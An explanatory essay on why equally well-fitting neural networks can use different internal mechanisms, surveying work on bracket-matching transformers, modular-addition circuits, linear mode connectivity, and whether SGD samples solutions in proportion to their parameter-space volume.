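# Measuring which internal strategies gradient descent prefers among equally good solutions

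## Why equal training loss does not settle how a network works

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Neural networks depend on it heavily because a training set rarely determines a single network. Two networks can give the same answers on every training example through different internal computations, or mechanisms, and then disagree on other inputs. Researchers have proposed several quantities that might predict which network training will produce. Some describe the shape of the loss around a solution, and others measure the number of bits needed to describe the solution. Judging these proposals requires some background on how networks learn and a test case with rival mechanisms that are simple enough to state.

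### Training and loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them through successive layers, and produces an output, such as the probability that a photograph shows a cat. The architecture (the number of layers and how they are connected) sets the form of the calculation, and the parameters determine the rest. Current language models use an architecture called the transformer.

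The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a classifier, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An example's loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9, and it falls towards zero as p approaches 1. Gradient descent lowers the training loss by repeatedly computing how steeply it rises or falls with each parameter, then changing every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, which takes less computation and adds noise. A training run also starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in random order. Numbers called seeds fix these random choices, so changing a seed gives a different run on the same data.

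Even a network with two parameters can reach zero training loss with different solutions. A network that outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂ and trains on one example, the input (1, 1) with target 1, has a squared-error loss of (a + b − 1)². Starting from a = b = 0, the loss is 1 and the slope is −2 in each parameter, so a step of size 0.1 moves both to 0.2 and cuts the loss to 0.36. Further steps lead to a = b = 0.5, where the loss is zero. If training starts from a = 0.6 and b = −0.6 instead, the initial loss and slopes are the same, so each parameter again rises by 0.5, and descent ends at a = 1.1 and b = −0.1, where the loss is also zero. On the input (1, 0), the first network outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.1. The training data don't favour either answer, so the difference comes entirely from the starting point.

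More testing of the usual kind would not reveal the difference between the two networks. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) distinguishes generalization within distribution, where new inputs come from the same process as the training data, from generalization out of distribution, where they come from a different one. If the process behind the toy example only produces inputs with x₁ = x₂, the two networks agree on all of them.

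### Why so many solutions share one loss

The zero-loss settings of the toy network form a line, a + b = 1, in the plane of possible parameters. Cooper (2018) proved a general version of this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. The theorem covers networks with n parameters, a smooth activation function (the non-linear step inside each neuron) and d training examples, where n is larger than d. Each example imposes one equation on the parameters, and each equation normally removes one dimension, so the settings that fit every example exactly form a smooth surface of dimension n − d. With a million parameters and ten thousand examples, the surface would have 990,000 dimensions. The theorem holds "generically", meaning that it may require an arbitrarily small change to the data. The surface can be empty if the architecture cannot fit the data, but Cooper showed that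 simple layered networks can fit it if they have a suitable activation function and a wide enough last hidden layer.

Many of these solutions have different parameters but compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. According to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), one extra neuron in each layer is enough to join such separate minima into a single connected surface of zero loss. The size of this surface is therefore a poor guide to whether it contains settings that treat new inputs differently.

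In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training distribution does not specify a unique solution. They argue that networks generalize differently because their internal algorithms and representations differ, so good scores on the training set or on standard evaluations cannot show what a network will do in a new setting. This is a position paper, and testing its claim requires a task whose competing algorithms can be written out in full.

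### The bracket task

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses such a task. A transformer reads a string of opening and closing brackets and answers true or false. Either of two rules could explain the correct answers.

Li and colleagues use "depth" for the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets read so far, going from left to right. The rule Equal-Count answers true if the depth ends at zero. The rule Nested answers true if the depth ends at zero and never goes below zero, which means that every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match.

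| String | Depth after each bracket | Equal-Count | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true |
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | false | false |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | true | false |

The two rules disagree only on the third string, which has equal counts but is not properly nested, and the training data contain no strings of that kind. Half of the training strings are properly nested and half have unequal counts, so both rules classify all of them correctly. The real strings all have even length, up to 40 brackets, so `(()(` could replace the example in the second row. The missing strings make up a large share of those with equal counts. Of the six equal-count strings of length four, two are nested and the other four never appear. At length 20, only one equal-count string in eleven is nested.

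The ambiguity here arises because two rules agree on every training string, and they would also agree on more data of the same kind. Having more parameters than data is not the cause. The transformers have between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and the training set holds 200,000 distinct strings, so Cooper's condition fails.

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on this task. They varied the depth (one, two or three layers), the number of attention heads per layer (the units that let a transformer look back at earlier symbols), and the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. They ran each combination with five random initializations and three orderings of the data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data. They then tested each network on 1,000 strings with equal counts in the wrong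 order, scoring "false" as correct, so a pure Nested network gets 100% and a pure Equal-Count network gets 0%.

| Layers | Runs | Exactly 0% (Equal-Count) | First-Symbol | At least 90% (close to Nested) | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

When Li and colleagues plotted the networks by the similarity of their answers on the test strings, they found an Equal-Count cluster, a Nested cluster and a third whose rule nobody had designed. Networks in the third cluster answer true whenever the first bracket is an opening one, and score about 55% because about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. But they cannot be using this First-Symbol rule on strings like those in training, because it would get half of the negative examples there wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked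 up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. In support of this, the rule survived only in one-layer networks without weight decay, in 18 of 30 runs.

They read the clusters as evidence that following a rule is all or nothing. The one-layer networks fit that reading well, but most of the deeper ones score somewhere between the extremes, and only three of the 270 networks rejected every test string as the Nested rule requires. These networks often follow Equal-Count exactly, while "Nested" is best read as describing a tendency.

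Depth and weight decay change the proportions most. No one-layer network learned Nested, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks spread across the whole range. Weight decay pushes one-layer and three-layer networks towards Equal-Count and two-layer networks towards Nested. The rule it favours therefore changes with the number of layers, which makes it hard to say that the penalty selects "the simpler rule". Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the setting. The number of attention heads made no significant difference, but the kind of architecture did. Every LSTM, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, scored above 60% on the test strings, so none of them learned Equal-Count.

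Chance also affects how a network generalizes. Changing only the initialization or only the data order moved test accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases, and the two had about equal influence. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained 100 networks on the original data, using ten initializations and ten data orders, and again found two groups. Most networks were near Equal-Count and some were near Nested, with a mean test accuracy of 31% across all of them. They also shifted the proportions by adding training strings on which both rules agree.

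Li and colleagues found a similar split in a task closer to language, where a transformer turns an English statement into a question. On the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gives the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule produces a question starting with "Doesn't" and the second produces one starting with "Does". All 79 networks shared one configuration and differed essentially only in their seeds. All were perfect on the kind of sentence used in training, yet they divided into two clusters.

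Much larger systems show the same pattern in their scores. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six seeds of a speech-recognition model differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on held-out recordings from their training source, and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. Error rates alone cannot show whether the six models use different mechanisms or the same mechanism with varying reliability. The bracket task is more useful for distinguishing these possibilities because each rule predicts an answer for every string.

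### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The claim that training "favours" Equal-Count is about probabilities, and much of the literature states it in Bayesian terms. A prior is a probability distribution over the possibilities before any data are seen. Suppose someone fills a network with random parameters many times, and 3 in 1,000 of the resulting networks follow Equal-Count, 1 in 1,000 follow Nested, and the rest follow neither. Those fractions are the prior, though the true shares for Equal-Count and Nested would be far smaller.

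The posterior is the distribution after updating on the training data. The training strings rule out the 996 and leave the other four, so the posterior is 75% Equal-Count and 25% Nested. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so the data cannot change the three-to-one ratio between them, and the preference for Equal-Count comes entirely from the prior.

Wang and Murfet write the posterior density at a parameter setting w as proportional to φ(w) · exp(−n·L(w)), where φ is the prior density, n the number of examples and L the average loss. With 100 examples, a loss of 0.01 multiplies the prior by 0.37 and a loss of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.14. Settings with equal loss have their priors multiplied by the same factor. The posterior probability of a rule is proportional to the sum of this product over every setting that implements it, so a rule with more low-loss settings in regions of high prior density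 is more probable.

SGD does not compute this posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that the parameters SGD finds need not be the ones that rank highest under the posterior, and Wang and Murfet treat the correspondence between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. Any argument that training will find a solution because it ranks highest under the posterior depends on that hypothesis.

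Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q. In bits, it is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over the possible outcomes x. In the example, the posterior gives each surviving rule 250 times its prior probability, so the divergence of posterior from prior is log₂ 250, or about 8 bits. Equal-Count and Nested both become more probable by the same factor, so this update gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Reversing the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because the prior gives weight to networks that the posterior excludes.

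The same formula can compare the outputs of two networks. If an Equal-Count network gives `))((` a 99% chance of being true and a Nested network gives it 1%, the divergence on that string is about 6.5 bits. On `(())`, which both networks give 99%, the divergence is zero. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) applies this kind of comparison to language models that differed only in their seeds, averaging over tokens (words or pieces of words). The models' predictions first became more similar, then less similar. Later in training, only the larger models' predictions slowly became more similar again.

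The bracket rules are harmless, but the same kind of gap in the data could allow networks that differ in more important ways. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training may settle on a simple, misaligned solution instead of the more complex one its designers intended. One relevant contrast is between a goal-directed network, which represents an outcome and chooses actions that bring it about, and a heuristic network, which applies rules of thumb that worked in training. The two could reach the same loss. The question is which solution training favours when the losses are equal, and whether anyone can measure that preference between a goal-directed network and a heuristic one.

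## How to tell that two networks use different mechanisms

Li and colleagues could sort their bracket networks because they knew two of the rival rules in advance. For most networks, nobody has a list of candidate rules, and a comparison depends on how researchers choose to define "equally good" and "different."

### When two networks are equally good

The simplest standard is a threshold on the training loss. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call a parameter setting a minimizer if its loss is below some small number ε, so any two settings under the threshold count as equal. One could instead require equal loss on held-out data (new examples from the training source), or the same answer on every training input. These standards select different pairs. Suppose that a training set has 100 examples, that ε is 0.05, and that three classifiers perform as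 follows:

| Network | Probability given to the correct label | Training loss | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on all 100 examples | 0.105 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 on all 100 examples | 0.010 | 0 |
| C | 0.999 on 99 examples, 0.01 on one | 0.047 | 1 |

B and C meet the threshold, but A does not. If the networks must give the same answers, A and B match and C is excluded. Held-out loss depends on examples outside the table, so it could rank the three in any order. Held-out loss matters most when one network has memorized its training set, because that network can match a network that learned the rule on every training example and still fail on new ones.

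*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 copies of Google's language model BERT, each trained further (fine-tuned) on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out pairs, so they were equally good by that measure. But two copies gave the same label on only 93.1% of examples on average, so a test that required identical answers would count them as different.

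### Three ways to differ

Networks that use different mechanisms can produce different outputs off distribution, which is how the bracket test separated Equal-Count from Nested. This method requires someone to think of test inputs for which the candidate mechanisms would produce different outputs.

Two networks can also differ in which changes to the input affect them. Lubana and colleagues change one attribute of the input, such as the background of a photograph, and keep the rest fixed. A network is invariant to the change if its average loss does not rise, and two networks are "mechanistically similar" if they are invariant to the same set of changes. The researcher has to choose which changes to test, and two networks that both depend on the background count as similar even if they use it in different ways.

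Finally, networks can differ in their circuits, meaning the neurons, attention heads and connections that carry out the computation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a case where the three definitions give different results. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The networks they compared answered all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs correctly, so the networks' answers are identical on every input. Zhong and colleagues still found two different circuits.

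Both circuits place the numbers around a circle, which can be illustrated with a 12-hour dial. To add 10 and 3, the Clock circuit adds their angles: 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza circuit averages the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°. But the midpoint's distance from the centre varies. It is 0.97 of the radius for 0 + 1 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums equal 1 on the dial. For 10 + 4, the points are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre and has no direction.

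Clock gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers or a whole multiple of it. Pizza multiplies this score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the inputs a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles. A Clock network with three circles still scored 100%.

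Under the invariance definition, the two networks match in their answers but differ in the scores behind them. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 keeps the sum the same, so neither network changes its answer, but the answer's score changes under the Pizza formula and not under the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues measured this difference with distance irrelevance, which is near 0 when the correct answer's score depends only on a − b and near 1 when a − b has no influence. It was 0.17 for their Pizza example and 0.85 for their Clock example. Networks with little or no learned attention tended towards Pizza, those with more tended towards Clock, and some appeared to mix the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task used circles in the required way.

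It is now disputed whether the Clock and Pizza networks use different circuits. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the original networks and examined groups of neurons just after the attention step. A Clock circuit should put every pair of inputs on the rim of a circle at that stage, but both networks produced the filled disc expected of a Pizza circuit, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. The scores still differ between the two networks, but the networks may be using two versions of one algorithm.

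*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) reports that in all the networks studied, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together when you count around the circle in steps of a certain size. Neurons with different step sizes respond to different groups, and only the correct answer scores highly for every step size. On this more abstract account, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm. Whether two circuits count as different therefore depends on the level of description, which the researcher has to choose before measuring anything.

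### Linear mode connectivity

Reading a circuit takes long analysis even in a one-layer network. Linear mode connectivity is a cheaper test that needs only the parameters and the loss. For two networks with the same architecture and parameters θ_A and θ_B, it works as follows:

1. Mix the parameters by computing (1 − λ)·θ_A + λ·θ_B for values of λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5 every parameter is the average of the two originals.
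2. Run each mixed network on the data, without further training, and record its loss.
3. Take the highest loss on the line and subtract the average loss of the two original networks.

The result is the loss barrier, as *BUMP* (2026) defines it, and two networks are linearly connected if it is close to zero.

A low loss barrier between two networks does not prove that they work alike. The toy network a·x₁ + b·x₂ had solutions at (0.5, 0.5) and (1.1, −0.1). The weights sum to 1 at every point on the line between them, including their average (0.8, 0.2), so the loss is zero along the whole line. Yet on the input (1, 0), the first solution outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.1. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear systems.

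Two networks that use the same mechanism can also have a high barrier between them. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of x if one neuron passes on positive inputs and the other passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed. Their incoming weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two networks' incoming weights gives 0 for both neurons, so the network halfway between them outputs zero for every input. Researchers avoid this problem by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging, or by comparing networks that shared the early part of their training. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), these are the two settings in which linear connections commonly appear.

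### Early experiments on images and text

Lubana and colleagues tested whether loss barriers separate networks that use different mechanisms. They added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, and made the box's position depend on the class, so that a network could identify the class from either the box or the object. Networks trained with boxes lost much of their accuracy when the boxes were placed at random, while those trained without boxes did not. The straight line between the two kinds of network had a barrier even after the neurons were reordered, but a curved path of low loss was easy to find.

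Based on these results, they conjectured that if two minimizers cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. They showed that this holds for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. They did not conjecture the converse, so two minimizers that can be linearly connected may still be mechanistically dissimilar. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still describes the claim as a conjecture.

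They then used the idea to change a network's mechanism. They took networks trained on images, 60% of which had boxes, and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. One version used ordinary fine-tuning. The other added a term that rewards a barrier between the old and new parameters, and a term that makes the network's internal representations of images with and without boxes more similar.

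| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, with the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the reliance on the box largely intact, and the added terms removed it. This isn't a clean test of the barrier, because the representation term acts on the box directly, though Lubana and colleagues found that both terms were needed. The table also shows that whether the two networks count as equally good depends on the test images, since their scores are within two points on images without boxes and 27 points apart on images with them.

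Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied networks with no deliberately planted differences. They used the 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, which share their original training and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. For every pair, they measured the loss on 512 held-out examples at steps of one tenth along the line between the two networks' weights. They then grouped the networks by the "convexity gap", the highest barrier on any stretch of that line.

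The networks fell into two groups, which Juneja and colleagues compared on sentence pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". The second sentence uses the same main words but does not follow from the first. The larger group averaged 30.1% accuracy on these pairs and the smaller group, with 12 networks, averaged 9.6%, although they averaged 84.4% and 83.9% on ordinary MNLI examples. So a measurement on familiar data had separated networks that behave differently on unfamiliar data. But random guessing between "follows" and "does not follow" would score 50%, so even the better group relied heavily on shared words.

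The other results are less clear. On a task about duplicate questions, the two groups' F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) differed by only 0.012 on the unfamiliar test, at 0.436 and 0.424. On a grammar task, only one of 48 networks differed clearly from the rest. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was originally trained for longer, showed no clear groups. Simple distance between the parameters also predicted behaviour well, so the barrier may not be what matters.

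Later work gives more reason to doubt that a barrier between independently trained networks means they use different mechanisms. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found low or zero barriers between separately trained GPT-2 language models after aligning more kinds of symmetry than neuron order. A barrier that remains after reordering neurons may therefore come from an unaligned symmetry rather than a difference in mechanism. Barriers also vary between large models of similar size. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), the barrier stayed low for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B.

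### Whether a low-loss region is a mechanism

*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, an online essay, argues that different mechanisms need not occupy separate valleys, or basins, in the loss. Its evidence is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and only much later becomes accurate on new inputs. Interpretability research has shown that when a network learns modular addition, the circuits for the general algorithm begin to form almost at the start, while memorization still determines nearly all of the output. The network therefore builds both algorithms in a single descent. If each basin held only one algorithm, the network would instead settle in a memorizing basin and later move to a generalizing one.

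Lubana and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues linked generalization only to straight-line connections, as one reader of the essay pointed out. Another reader had taken both works to show the opposite of the essay's claim in more realistic networks, where sharing a basin went with similar generalization. But Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths of nearly constant loss between their two groups of BERT models. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), a path between two independently trained modular-addition networks kept the loss below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85% throughout. The paper conjectures that the whole low-loss region for that task is connected. If so, a connected region is far too large to identify a mechanism.

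Another reply keeps the link between basins and algorithms by defining a basin more strictly, as a set of parameter settings that share the same intermediate computations and differ only by internal symmetries. Under this definition, a grokking network passes through dozens of basins. The link is then true by definition, but the loss can no longer show where one basin ends, because settings on either side may have equal loss. Measuring the outputs as well as the loss along the straight line between two networks would help, and *Flat oceans* (2026) does this for pairs of digit classifiers that continue training from a shared checkpoint. Despite the objection, the BERT result still supports the narrower claim that a barrier on the straight line between networks with a common starting point can be evidence that they generalize differently.

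### Separating mechanisms by internal measurements

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, measured mechanisms by examining the networks' internals. A network learns in context when it adapts its predictions to the sequence it is reading without changing its parameters. Their two-layer transformers predicted the next symbol in long sequences that used an alphabet of ten symbols. Each training sequence came from one of K fixed random processes, in which the current symbol sets the probabilities for the next.

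A network can predict these sequences by generalizing or by memorizing. A generalizing network estimates the probabilities from the sequence, so it also works on new processes. A memorizing network uses the sequence to recognize which of the K processes produced it, then recalls that process's probabilities. Either method can use counts of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs, which makes four strategies. Gibson and colleagues worked out the ideal predictions for each strategy and used KL divergence to find which strategy's predictions were closest to a network's outputs.

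Gibson and colleagues then checked whether the internals differed too. In networks that generalized from pairs, the second attention layer located earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieved what had followed them, a circuit known as an induction head. In networks that memorized with pairs, the same layer spread its attention over the whole sequence and averaged the pairs into one vector. When they replaced this vector with one from a sequence generated by a different process, the network's predictions switched to match that process. This replacement test gives stronger evidence than a loss barrier because it shows what the component does.

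The number of training processes largely determined which circuit appeared. With fewer than about 94, networks memorized. With more, they formed an induction head first but later switched to memorizing, unless there were more than roughly 7,000 processes. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the 7,000 figure from how the delay before the switch grew with the number of processes. Of 64 networks trained at the lower boundary, some formed an induction head quickly and others never did, depending on the seed. Memorizing reaches a lower training loss, so the later switch is not a choice between equally good solutions.

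The same circuit can also produce different behaviours. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model that contained only the averaging circuit and could not form an induction head. The model predicted new processes as well as the ideal generalizing strategy when it was trained on enough processes and its vector had about 100 numbers or more, one for each possible pair of symbols. When it was trained on few processes, it memorized them, even if its vector had room for all 100 probabilities.

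## What it means for gradient descent to prefer a solution

Researchers use "prefer" to describe the share of training runs that end in a solution, the share of parameter space the solution occupies, or how early or easily training reaches it. Some of Gibson and colleagues' transformers formed an induction head early in training and switched to memorizing later, so whether training preferred the induction head or the memorizing circuit in those runs depends on which meaning is used. Researchers often use evidence about one of these meanings to support a claim about another.

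### Runs, volume and paths

The most direct measure of preference is the share of training runs that end in a given solution. In the bracket task, most one-layer networks followed Equal-Count exactly, so training preferred that rule in this sense. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines the quantity as the probability that an optimizer, starting from random parameters, arrives at a particular function once it has fitted the whole training set. The paper describes this probability as the size of the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to that function.

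A solution's volume is the fraction of randomly drawn parameter settings that implement it, counting only settings that fit the data. Measuring it involves no training, and the result depends on the distribution from which the settings are drawn.

A region's volume can differ greatly from the share of runs that end in it, as an example with one parameter shows. Suppose the parameter w lies between 0 and 100, and the loss is zero from 0 to 1 and from 98 to 100. Between 1 and 98 the loss rises steadily, and at 98 it drops straight to zero. The right-hand region holds two thirds of the zero-loss settings, so someone who guesses values at random until the loss is zero will land there two times in three. But if gradient descent starts from a uniformly random w and takes small steps, 97% of runs start on the slope and slide left. Only the 2% that start inside the right-hand region end there. Speed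 is also separate from where a run ends, since a run that starts at w = 90 takes far longer to reach zero loss than one that starts at 5, although both end in the left-hand region.

Real networks can also contain a solution that training fails to reach. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah et al., 2026) studied small networks that draw a picture, such as a skull, by computing a colour for each pixel position. The original networks build their pictures from reusable parts and came from Picbreeder, a system in which people breed images by repeatedly choosing the ones they like. Do and colleagues kept the weights that encode one network's wiring, randomized the others and retrained it with Adam, a common variant of SGD. Training recovered the reusable parts only partially, even though the original parameters were a known solution for that wiring. This result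 does not establish how much volume the solution occupies.

Grokking is closer to the toy example. According to *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, the generalizing solutions in grokking tasks occupy a much larger volume, but gradient-based optimizers settle too quickly, like a liquid that cools into glass, and get trapped in solutions that do not generalize, so training reaches the larger region late.

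### The volume hypothesis and its strong form

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposes the volume hypothesis, that training finds solutions that generalize well mainly because they occupy more of parameter space than solutions that generalize poorly. On this view, generalization depends mostly on the architecture, and any optimizer that fits the data would do about as well as SGD. The hypothesis concerns all the parameter settings that fit the data, while *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) considers only the volume around one trained network.

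The strong form of the hypothesis is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. If only settings that label every training example correctly count, this implies that each solution's share of runs equals its share of volume, which is not true in the toy example.

SGD does not sample the posterior exactly even inside a single basin, where there is no choice between solutions. Langevin dynamics samples the posterior by following the slope of the loss while adding the right amount of random noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would behave the same way if the noise from its random batches were constant everywhere and equally strong in every direction. SGD's noise does not meet these conditions. It comes from differences between the gradients of individual training examples. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient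 Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model this noise as proportional to the local curvature, so it is stronger where the loss curves more sharply.

In a basin with two directions, one 100 times as curved as the other, the posterior is ten times as wide along the gentle direction, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature. Under SGD, the steep direction has 100 times the noise variance but also a pull towards the minimum that is 100 times as strong. For small steps these cancel, so SGD spreads equally far in both directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate (the step size) first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and that this bouncing can approximate the posterior if the settings are right. In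 the two-direction example, changing the learning rate would change the size of the region SGD explores but not its shape.

SGD might still arrive at each kind of solution about as often as the posterior predicts, even if its distribution within each basin differs from the posterior's.

### Comparing training with random sampling

Mingard and colleagues tested for that looser agreement. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset. They ran SGD a million times, stopping each run when the network classified every training image correctly, and recorded the labels it gave 100 test images. They counted each list of 100 labels as one function, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. For the Bayesian side, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, an approximation to random networks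 that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide.

The distributions of functions found by Bayesian sampling and SGD were close. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both, and their probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.61% for the Bayesian samples and 1.88% for SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the posterior determines the outcome to first order, while the choice of optimizer, batch size and learning rate has second-order effects.

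Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 test images from the same source as the training images, which limits what this result can show about mechanisms. By that standard, Equal-Count and Nested would be one function. The experiment supports the claim that SGD and random sampling generalize similarly in distribution, but it is not evidence about which of two rules training favors when both are correct there. The Gaussian process also represents infinitely wide networks, so it does not directly measure volume in the trained networks.

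Chiang and colleagues avoided the approximation by sampling real networks. Their "guess-and-check" method draws every parameter uniformly at random and repeats until a network classifies the whole training set correctly. With very small training sets, these networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. The method is impractical for much larger training sets because the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of examples. A random labelling matches 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion.

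Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement to the initial weights that Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. They were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes a network's outputs very large. Once such a network gets the training labels right, its loss is tiny, so the slope is close to zero and SGD stops improving the network. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method, each fitted to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller, standard initial weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

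Guess-and-check's results did not change, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant in these networks rescales the outputs without changing any predicted label. So the volumes stayed fixed while the outcome of training changed by almost 13 percentage points. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already made no training errors, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

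The comparison may be unfair because the two methods match on training errors but not on loss. SGD keeps pushing examples away from the boundary between classes after it has labelled them correctly, whereas guess-and-check stops at the first success. Peleg and Hein partly addressed this by stopping SGD after a single pass through the data, when its losses (adjusted for the scale of the weights) were similar to those of the random networks. The SGD networks still generalized better at the same adjusted loss.

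They also varied the size of the networks. Extra width helped SGD but made little difference to random networks, which suggests that the benefit comes from the optimizer. Extra depth hurt random networks and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helped random networks, but they compared networks at equal adjusted loss. Peleg and Hein found that a different adjustment reversed the trend. All these results come from two-class tasks with at most 32 training images.

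### Measuring volume with more data

Physicists have methods for measuring volumes too small to find by random guessing, and they call the logarithm of such a volume entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, measured it for a small network that learned to classify points on a spiral. Among the network's settings with very low training loss, those in the largest regions had very high test accuracy. That accuracy increased with the network's depth, which did not happen in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

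*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind the noise model, extended the approach to four tasks. It estimated how much of parameter space lies at each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common test performance generally matched or beat that of networks trained with SGD, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The advantage over SGD was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

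Networks sampled by volume can differ from trained ones in ways that test accuracy does not show. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared two kinds of network that generalize on modular arithmetic, one sampled by volume and the other trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. After both kinds had memorized new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones kept about 75%.

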